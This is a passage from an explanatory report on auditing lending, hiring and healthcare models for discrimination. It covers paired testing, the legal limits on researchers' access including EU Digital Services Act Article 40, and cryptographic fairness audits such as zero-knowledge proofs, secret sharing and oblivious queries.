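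A tester who applies to a real employer tests the whole hiring process, including its recruiters, so a gap in outcomes between groups may show that the employer discriminates without showing that the model does. The method suits hiring better than lending or healthcare. Lying on a loan application can be a federal crime in the US, so testers generally stop at asking for information or quotes, as the group that tested Upstart did. In healthcare, the method fails because outsiders cannot add invented patients to a hospital's records.

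### The legal risks

Unlike a tester who asks a landlord about a flat, a tester who opens an account on a job site usually has to accept terms of service, which often forbid false identities and automated data collection (scraping). If the tester breaks them, the company can close the account or sue for breach of contract. In 2022 a federal court found that hiQ Labs, which sold analyses of data scraped from LinkedIn, had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. A researcher would probably owe less in damages than a business, but may be unable to afford a legal defence. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that the social network X has been especially aggressive in suing researchers, and that Facebook threatened AlgorithmWatch in 2021.

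Researchers now have less reason to fear criminal liability. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a federal crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. The researchers in Sandvig v. Barr feared that breaking a website's terms would violate the act. Two of them wanted to create fictitious job seekers and vacancies on hiring sites to see whether the ranking algorithms discriminated. In March 2020 a federal judge in Washington ruled that merely breaching a public website's terms would not violate the act, and dismissed the case because the researchers no longer had a prosecution to fear.

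The Supreme Court gave that reading strong support in Van Buren v. United States (2021). It held that a police officer who took money to search a licence-plate database had not exceeded authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was forbidden. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but did not decide whether a contract can close access or only a technical barrier such as a password can. An auditor is therefore fairly safe submitting applications through a public careers page, but not borrowing an employer's password to run the vendor's model.

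Copyright law also bans bypassing technical locks that protect copyrighted works, including software. The Library of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. In October 2024 it refused one for researchers who test generative AI for bias and other faults, although the Justice Department had supported the idea. The Copyright Office reasoned that the obstacles researchers described, such as account bans, came mainly from companies' terms and not from the ban on bypassing locks. That is plausible for an auditor who only submits inputs, but one who has to bypass a technical barrier may still be liable, because the existing exemption for security research does not clearly cover tests for bias.

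In the EU, researchers who collect real people's data must meet the GDPR duties described earlier, including the limits on ethnicity and health data. Paired testing largely avoids this problem because its applicants are invented. Scraped profiles and donated records still raise it, particularly if a donor's records also contain information about other people.

### Protection from lawsuits, or a right to data

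A legal safe harbour would protect people who audit in good faith. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules on privacy and disclosure, and not to suspend their accounts. The second promise matters because a company can stop an audit by closing an account, without going to court. But the companies most eager to avoid scrutiny are the least likely to make a voluntary promise, and even a statutory safe harbour would not give auditors the protected attributes or records they lack.

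Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes a plan for outside audits proposed by Deborah Raji, a researcher on algorithmic accountability. A national system would collect reports of harm to help decide what to audit first. An oversight board would set standards and certify auditors, and a regulator would give them access to company data. Raji suggested the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, as the regulator because it already has broad powers to obtain information and a process for vetting outside auditors.

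Raji's plan would give a civil-rights group evidence it could never get by submitting applications. However, the plan depends on a regulator that wants the audits done. A regulator's willingness can change quickly, as shown by the federal agencies' retreat from disparate impact since 2025.

The EU has gone furthest, with a right to data in Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, the law on online platforms:

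| Route | What the auditor gains | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour | Protection from lawsuits and account bans, but no new data | Anyone who follows the agreed rules |
| Raji's plan | Company data, through a regulator | Certified auditors |
| Article 40(4) | Platforms' non-public data | Vetted researchers at research organisations |
| Article 40(12) | Platforms' public data | Researchers free of commercial interests, including those at non-profit groups |

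Article 40 covers only services that the European Commission has designated as very large, which means about 10% of the EU's population uses them each month. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists LinkedIn among them and reports that the Commission added ChatGPT in August 2026. A researcher could ask for data on how LinkedIn distributes job advertisements. Nobody can use Article 40 to examine a bank's credit model, a hospital's sepsis alerts or a typical vendor's screening tool.

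### How vetted access works

To see non-public data, researchers apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that oversees platforms. The coordinator in the country where the platform is based decides, and for most of the largest platforms that is Ireland. Under the conditions reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. They must also show that they need the data to study "systemic risks", which include harm to fundamental rights, and publish their results free of charge.

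If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a reasoned request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, arguing that it does not have the data or that access would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets. With its request, it must propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the purpose. The coordinator has another 15 days to decide. The platform can ask for mediation, but the outcome does not bind the coordinator.

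According to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), commercial considerations are not an automatic ground for refusing researchers access to data, though they may justify stricter conditions, such as the coordinator requiring researchers to work in a secure environment without copying the data. The Court of Justice treated trade secrets in much the same way in Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A platform that believes a researcher is entitled to no data may have to appeal against the request itself, according to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.

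The regulation also makes it easier to share special category data, a problem that Article 4a of the AI Act leaves unsolved. According to its preamble, the regulation satisfies the GDPR's public-interest exception when a platform has to share such data. A platform can therefore give a vetted researcher data that reveal ethnicity, whereas condition (d) of Article 4a may forbid a bank from showing such data to its own auditor. Researchers still need their own lawful basis and must assess the risks to the people in the data.

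### The first applications

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe applying on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator rejected them the following February, finding that they had failed five of the seven conditions. Although they worked full-time at universities, it found that they had not proved they were researchers, because their documents were not in one of its official languages. It also wanted more information about security, commercial independence and why they needed the data.

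Goanta and Iamnitchi largely blame themselves for treating a legal procedure like a grant application. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data-protection officer and security staff from the start. This may be reasonable for very sensitive data. But the team failed badly even though two of its members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so less experienced applicants will struggle.

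By 19 May 2026, Digital Services Coordinators had received 49 applications from researchers seeking data access (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). Bruns reported from a conference on 16 September that none had yet been approved (*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine*, 2026).

Access to public data, which researchers request from the platform itself, has a longer record. X granted no applications in the first five months after the duty to provide access began in 2023, and Marsh and Seiling report an acceptance rate of 4.7% in May 2024. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. The Commission found that a contractual ban on scraping public data contradicts Article 40(12).

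X has since agreed to stop contractually barring eligible researchers from scraping, and has six months from July 2026 to carry out its plan, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). It is also challenging the decision in court, arguing among other things that the Commission read Article 40(12) too broadly, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-120/26* (2026).

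Researchers with official access may still get incomplete data. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, ran test accounts on Instagram and TikTok during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections. They recorded every post the accounts saw, then looked for those posts through the platforms' research tools. Instagram's minimum follower count alone excluded 49% of the posts. TikTok's tool supplied 32 of the 186 data fields that its website sent to a user's browser. The researchers could not have known what was missing without their test accounts, so a right to official data does not remove the need for adversarial audits.

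### The gap in the AI Act

Hartmann and colleagues argue that the AI Act should have included a right like the one in Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, at least for high-risk systems. They also want the Digital Services Act to give journalists and campaign groups more access, because paid auditors may try to please their clients. X's behaviour supports that concern. Bekavac and Palmieri report that X changed auditors after receiving the only critical report in the first round of audits required by the Digital Services Act.

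Their criticism of the AI Act addressed the 2024 text, but it appears to hold after the 2026 amendments. Article 4a lets vendors and deployers use sensitive data but gives outside researchers no such permission, and the act gives its inspection powers to public authorities.

An outsider can still use those powers indirectly. The act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach. A campaign group that finds a gap by sending paired applications could also give the results to an equality body, which could request the vendor's documents and, if necessary, a technical test. The group would have no right to see that evidence or insist on the test.

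### What companies object to

Companies worry that a published audit will help people game the model. If an auditor reveals that a certain phrase raises an applicant's score, other applicants will copy it. This is a good reason to keep some details private, or to tell the vendor first and publish later, as security researchers do. It doesn't justify suppressing an impact ratio, which applicants can't use to raise their scores. Companies can also game audits, but that is harder if they don't know who is testing them.

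Leaks are a more serious concern when researchers receive internal data. Bruns reports that platforms told the EU that researchers would be careless with sensitive information, although the same platforms sell data to paying customers. X charged $5,000 a month for access equivalent to what researchers wanted. Those sales undermine its objection to sharing public posts, but not to sharing private data, which needs safeguards such as secure environments.

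Outsiders can also raise false alarms. If a group tests 100 employers that all treat applicants fairly, and reports every gap that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, it will wrongly accuse about five. A campaign group may be tempted to publish only those five results. It can reduce the risk of false accusations by announcing its method in advance and testing the five again, since the chance that any of them would fail a second time is less than one in four. A wrongly accused employer can also publish its own figures, which would usually be more complete than a tester's.

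In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who had volunteers install a browser extension that copied the political advertisements they saw. Facebook said the project collected information about people who had not consented, and that an earlier privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required it to act. The researchers replied that they collected advertisements, not users' private information. Samuel Levine, then at the commission and now head of the New York City department that enforces the hiring law, wrote to Facebook that the settlement did not bar exceptions for good-faith research.

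## Cryptographic audits of a model that stays secret

Companies resist audits partly because an auditor learns much more about a model than whether it is fair, and may leak that information. Cryptography can limit what the auditor learns to little more than whether the model is fair. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else, and researchers have designed such proofs for statements about a model's fairness.

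### Proving an impact ratio in four steps

Suppose a lender wants to convince an auditor that its credit model's impact ratio is at least 0.80, the four-fifths threshold.

1. The lender commits to the model. It puts the model's parameters and a random number through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Nobody can work out the model from this string, and the lender cannot in practice find a second model that fits it. The string is a cryptographic commitment.
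2. The auditor sends the lender test data, which consists of applications from people whose group the auditor knows.
3. The lender runs the model on these applications and sends back a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model's impact ratio is at least 0.80.
4. Whenever the lender decides a real application, it gives the customer a proof that the committed model made the decision.

Proof systems handle multiplication more easily than division, so the lender can restate the ratio. Suppose the test data cover 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the model approves 300 of the men and 250 of the women, a ratio of 0.83. Multiplying out the fractions turns "at least 0.80" into a comparison of whole numbers:

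5 × 250 × 1,000 ≥ 4 × 300 × 1,000

The left side is 1,250,000 and the right side is 1,200,000, so the model passes. The lender has to prove this comparison and the calculations behind all 2,000 decisions. Roughly, it commits to the intermediate numbers, and the auditor replies with random challenges. If any step were wrong, the lender's answers would almost certainly fail. The lender mixes random numbers into its answers so that they reveal nothing about the model.

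Such a proof needs three properties. Completeness means that an honest lender whose model meets the threshold can convince the auditor. Soundness means that a lender whose model falls short, for example by approving only 230 women, a ratio of 0.77, has only a negligible chance of convincing the auditor. Zero knowledge means that the auditor learns only that the ratio is at least 0.80, not whether it is 0.83 or 0.99.

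An auditor learns far less this way than by querying the model. In the earlier example of a simple credit score, exact scores for 21 applications revealed the whole formula. The proof in the fourth step also shows which model produced a decision. Auditors who saw only decisions could not tell this in Goyal and colleagues' experiments. But customers still see their own results and could pool them to copy the model.

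### Why the test data must be fresh

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter definition of security for these audits. The guarantee must hold, within a stated margin, for the whole population from which the auditor draws the data, whereas many earlier schemes certify a model's behaviour only on the audit data. The auditor must therefore choose the test data independently of the model and its training data, and reveal them only after the lender has committed to the model. A public benchmark does not qualify, because the lender may have seen it.

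Luck and colleagues work out the margin for a gap in approval rates. Let *t* be the largest gap the auditor wants to allow, *n* the number of people in the smaller group, and δ a margin that the auditor chooses. The auditor accepts the model if the measured gap is no more than *t* + 2δ. A model whose true gap is at most *t* will then pass, and one whose true gap is more than *t* + 4δ will fail. The chance of error in either case is at most

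4 × e^(−2nδ²).

With *t* at 5 percentage points and δ at 2, the auditor needs about 10,400 people in each group to keep this chance below one in a thousand. Passing then shows only that the true gap is no more than 13 points. Lowering that limit to 9 points takes about 41,500 people per group. The formula is cautious because it holds for any model, and ordinary statistical approximations would roughly halve the uncertainty. Even so, if a minority makes up 5% of applicants, the auditor needs about 208,000 applications to find 10,400 of its members.

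The auditor normally reveals the test data during the audit and so needs new data for the next one. Luck and colleagues suggest either keeping the test data hidden with further cryptography or auditing the model continuously on its real users.

### Proofs about groups and proofs about individuals

An early design, Confidential-PROFITT by Shamsabadi and co-authors, covers decision trees, models that sort people through a series of yes-or-no questions. The company trains the tree with a method that limits the gap between groups. It then commits to the tree and its training data, and proves that the paths the training records take through the tree stay within set fairness limits. Luck and colleagues point out that the guarantee depends on the company committing to its real training data.

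*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each customer a personal certificate that states a distance. The model makes the same decision for everyone whose income, debts and other ordinary data lie within that distance of the customer's, whatever their race or sex. If changing only the customer's sex would reverse the decision, the distance is zero.

This would expose direct discrimination, but the figure is hard to interpret. A borrower just above the cut-off has a short distance even if the model ignores sex, because a slightly lower income would also change the result. The certificates also do not measure disparate impact. In the earlier example, where the model penalised career breaks, every woman it rejected could hold a valid certificate while women as a group advanced at 0.70 times the men's rate.

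*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) returns to group fairness and tests it on real customers. The company first proves that its committed model keeps the gap between groups within a limit on a dataset that it or the auditor supplies. Each customer who later applies exchanges digitally signed messages with the company and sends the auditor a commitment to the application and the decision, without revealing either. At the audit, the company proves that the gap across all its customers is within the limit. It also proves, for a random sample from each group, that the records are unaltered and that the committed model made the decisions.

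The sample can be small, and its size does not need to grow with the number of customers. If the auditor checks 3,800 decisions from each group, a company that misstates its gap by half a percentage point has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of going undetected.

As published, however, the design closes the gap by giving each protected group its own cut-off score. US employment law has expressly forbidden different cut-offs by race or sex since 1991, and a US lender that lowered its cut-off for one race would be treating applicants differently because of race. The proof would also work with a single cut-off, but the lender would then have to reduce the gap another way.

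### Running times and accuracy

The computation a proof requires depends mainly on the size of the model and on what the company proves. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) measures it for the direct method, in which the company proves every decision on a test set, and for a shortcut the paper introduces, and compares the two.

| Design | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Yadav and colleagues | Small neural network | 1.17 minutes per customer on average, on German credit data |
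| Franzese and colleagues | Logistic regression (a formula based on a weighted sum) | 10 to 157 seconds to certify, about 0.23 seconds per customer, and about 83 minutes for an audit that checks 7,600 decisions |
| Direct method, as Zhang and colleagues ran it | Logistic regression, 45,222 records | 5.4 seconds |
| Direct method, as Zhang and colleagues ran it | Small neural network, 45,222 records | 40 seconds |
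| Shortcut by Zhang and colleagues | Neural network with 47 million parameters | 343 seconds |

The audit by Franzese and colleagues takes longer than the direct method, largely because the company has to match its records to the commitments that customers sent. Both teams used ordinary laptops, so a lender with a simple credit score could run either method. Proof files can be large, at 168 megabytes for the direct method with logistic regression and about 1.2 gigabytes for the largest network, but the auditor can check even the largest network's proof in 16 seconds.

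Proofs take much longer for large models. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that the design by Franzese and colleagues would need 115 days for a network of 42.5 million parameters. They also report that zkLLM, the most recent system they cite for large language models, took 15 minutes on graphics chips to prove a single output from a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving 20,800 test decisions one after another would take about seven months, which is too slow for most employers who screen applicants with a language model.

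The shortcut by Zhang and colleagues avoids running the model on anyone's data. The company calculates an upper limit on the gap from the model's parameters and general facts about the population, such as how far average income differs between the two groups. It then proves that it calculated the limit correctly. This is fast, but the limits are too loose to mean much on their own. For one network, the real gap in approval rates was 0.138 and the limit was 98.37, although no such gap can exceed 1.

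Zhang and colleagues suggest using the limit as a score for comparing models of the same design. In their tests, fairer versions of a model scored lower, but the scores were not proportional to the real gaps. Two versions of the same network had real gaps of 9.5 and 0.7 percentage points but scores of 56.99 and 54.79. A regulator could not translate the four-fifths rule into such a score.

They also measured how much accuracy their neural networks lost when they trained them to be fairer:

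| Benchmark data | Gap before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income, by sex) | 13.8 and 0.7 points | 80.5% and 79.7% |
| German (credit, by sex) | 8.7 and 1.4 points | 75.0% and 71.0% |
| COMPAS (reoffending, by ethnicity) | 24.9 and 0.0 points | 66.6% and 52.2% |

These losses come from changing the model, not from the proof, so a company would face them under any audit that set the same limit. They vary widely. The income model became almost perfectly even across groups and lost little accuracy, while the reoffending model ended up hardly better than a coin toss. The German test set had only 300 people, so its loss of 4 points means 12 more wrong predictions.

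### Splitting the protected attributes between two parties

All of these proofs hide the model, but someone still has to hold each person's race or sex. Secure computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their data, can avoid that. One way is to split each answer into two meaningless numbers. An applicant codes her group as 1 or 0, sends a random number to the lender, and sends the auditor whatever number makes the last two digits of the sum come to 01 or 00:

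| Applicant | Group | Lender receives | Auditor receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Minority (1) | 37 | 64 |
| B | Majority (0) | 82 | 18 |
| C | Minority (1) | 5 | 96 |

Neither column reveals anyone's group. But the lender's numbers add up to 124 and the auditor's to 178, which makes 302 in total. The last two digits, 02, are the number of minority applicants among the three.

This method solves the problem from the first section, in which 183 of 700 applicants advanced and nobody had recorded their sex. If applicants had split their answers this way, using three digits, the employer and the auditor could have added up their numbers once for everyone and once for those who advanced. They would have found 300 women, of whom 63 advanced, which gives a ratio of 0.70. The auditor would have to know which numbered applicants advanced, though more elaborate methods can hide that too.

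Franzese and colleagues describe a design by Kilbertus and co-authors that goes further. Applicants split their protected attributes into shares, one for a company and one for a regulator, and send the rest of their data openly to the company. The company and the regulator train a fair logistic regression model together, and the regulator can later check that the company's decisions match it. The attributes stay secret only as long as the company and the regulator do not combine their shares.

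### Synthetic records and hidden queries

*P2NIA* starts from the problem that an outside auditor does not know what a company's applicants are like. In its example, a model trained to predict Californians' incomes had a real gap of 0.01 between men and women. An auditor who tested it on people from another state would have misjudged that gap by 0.13 on average.

Under the proposed remedy, the auditor tells the company how many records it wants and which protected attribute to include. The company runs its model on internal records, then builds either a generator of synthetic records or a method of adding noise. It uses this to create the audit data, which it sends to the auditor with the model's predictions. The auditor then calculates the gap without querying the model.

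Synthetic records can hide large disparities. *P2NIA* reduces that risk by making its generators preserve the relationship between the protected attribute, the prediction and the true outcome. Its estimates were much closer to the truth than those of an auditor who made up applicants at random. However, its main comparisons set the privacy parameter ε at 10, which is weak protection. At that setting, the noise method would change a yes-or-no entry in about one of every 22,000 records. Stronger privacy settings made the estimates less accurate. The scheme also includes no proof that the predictions came from the model the company really uses.

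Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, instead hide the auditor's choice of cases from the company. The company and the auditor agree on a long list of candidate applications, and the company records its model's decision on each. The auditor then looks up the decisions for a secret sample. For each lookup, it sends an encrypted list with a 1 in the position it wants and a 0 everywhere else. The company, which cannot read the encrypted list, multiplies it by the table of decisions, and the auditor decrypts the result to get the decision it asked for.

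A lookup took about a millisecond in a 128-kibibyte table, which can hold roughly a million yes-or-no decisions, and 3.6 seconds in an 8-gibibyte table. The company does not have to change its model. Because the company cannot tell which cases count, it would have to alter many more answers to conceal a gap, and the auditor can catch some alterations by including cases whose true answers it already knows. With 20 such cases, the chance of noticing that a company had concealed half its gap rose from 9% to a still low 17% on one credit dataset, and from 37% to 60% on COMPAS data by race. Godinot and colleagues call the method a proof of concept.

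The designs hide different things from different parties:

| Design | Hidden from the auditor | Hidden from the company | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential-PROFITT | Model and training data | Nothing | The company committed to its real training data |
| Yadav and colleagues | Model (customers do the checking) | Nothing | The company published the same commitment for everyone |
| Franzese and colleagues | Model and customers' data, but not the size of each group | Nothing | Customers give true data, and no two parties collude |
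| Zhang and colleagues | Parameters, but not the number and size of the network's layers | Nothing | The general facts about the population are right |
| Split attributes | Each person's group | Each person's group | The two parties do not combine their numbers |
| *P2NIA* | Model and real records | Nothing | The predictions come from the model in use |
| Godinot and colleagues | Model and all decisions outside the sample | Which cases count | The candidate list resembles real applicants |

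### Whether proofs dissolve the legal conflict

A vendor could argue that these methods end the conflict between audits and secrecy, since the model stays private, nobody needs to see an individual's race, and the public still learns whether the model passes. The argument is largely right about trade secrets. An auditor who never receives the model cannot leak it, so it would hardly matter if the auditor also worked for a competitor. A vendor that refused this kind of audit would need a reason other than secrecy.

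The argument is much weaker for protected attributes, because a proof guarantees the arithmetic but not the labels that go into it. A lender that estimated its applicants' race could prove that its ratio was 0.85 on those estimates, and the real ratio could still be different. The design by Franzese and colleagues assumes that every application includes the protected attribute, which US lenders are generally not allowed to ask for except in home mortgage applications. In the EU, condition (d) of Article 4a may stop a bank and its auditor from exchanging test data that include ethnicity.

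Splitting the answers helps most here, because neither party sees them. A bank could plausibly argue that an auditor who holds only meaningless numbers has not accessed anyone's ethnicity, but a regulator would have to accept that argument, and applicants would still have to answer the question.

A regulator or a statute should set the fairness measure before the company commits to a model, because a company that picks its own measure can pick one that its model passes. Franzese and colleagues cover four definitions of group fairness, and a model can pass one and fail another. A correct proof of the impact ratio would have hidden the bias against Black patients in the algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their illness. Several of the designs also compare only two groups, while New York City's law requires 23 ratios, and each additional group needs enough people of its own.

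The commitment covers the model but not what people do with it. A recruiter can ignore the model's grade, and an employer can move the cut-off unless the commitment includes it. A lender needs a new commitment and a new audit each time it retrains its model.

A zero-knowledge proof reveals only that the claim being proved is true, so it does not explain what caused the result. A rejected applicant would learn that the ratio was above 0.80, but not that the model penalised career breaks. If the ratio was too low, the company would have no proof to show, and the applicant would have no evidence about business necessity or a less discriminatory alternative. In principle, a lender could also commit to the alternative models it rejected and prove how accurate and fair each one was, but none of these designs includes that step.

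None of the laws discussed so far requires a cryptographic proof, and none appears to accept one in place of what it requires. While proofs are voluntary, a company with a poor ratio can stay silent, and nobody can tell it apart from a company that never attempted one. The technology is also at an early stage, and the published tests used public benchmark data, not live models at lenders, employers or hospitals.

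US mortgage lending may be the most promising place to start. Lenders already collect data on race, but the public files leave out credit scores, so a lender can always attribute a racial gap in approval rates to them. A lender could prove that approval rates for Black and white applicants with similar credit scores differ by no more than 2 percentage points, without publishing anyone's score. Outsiders could check the number of applications in the proof against the public files.
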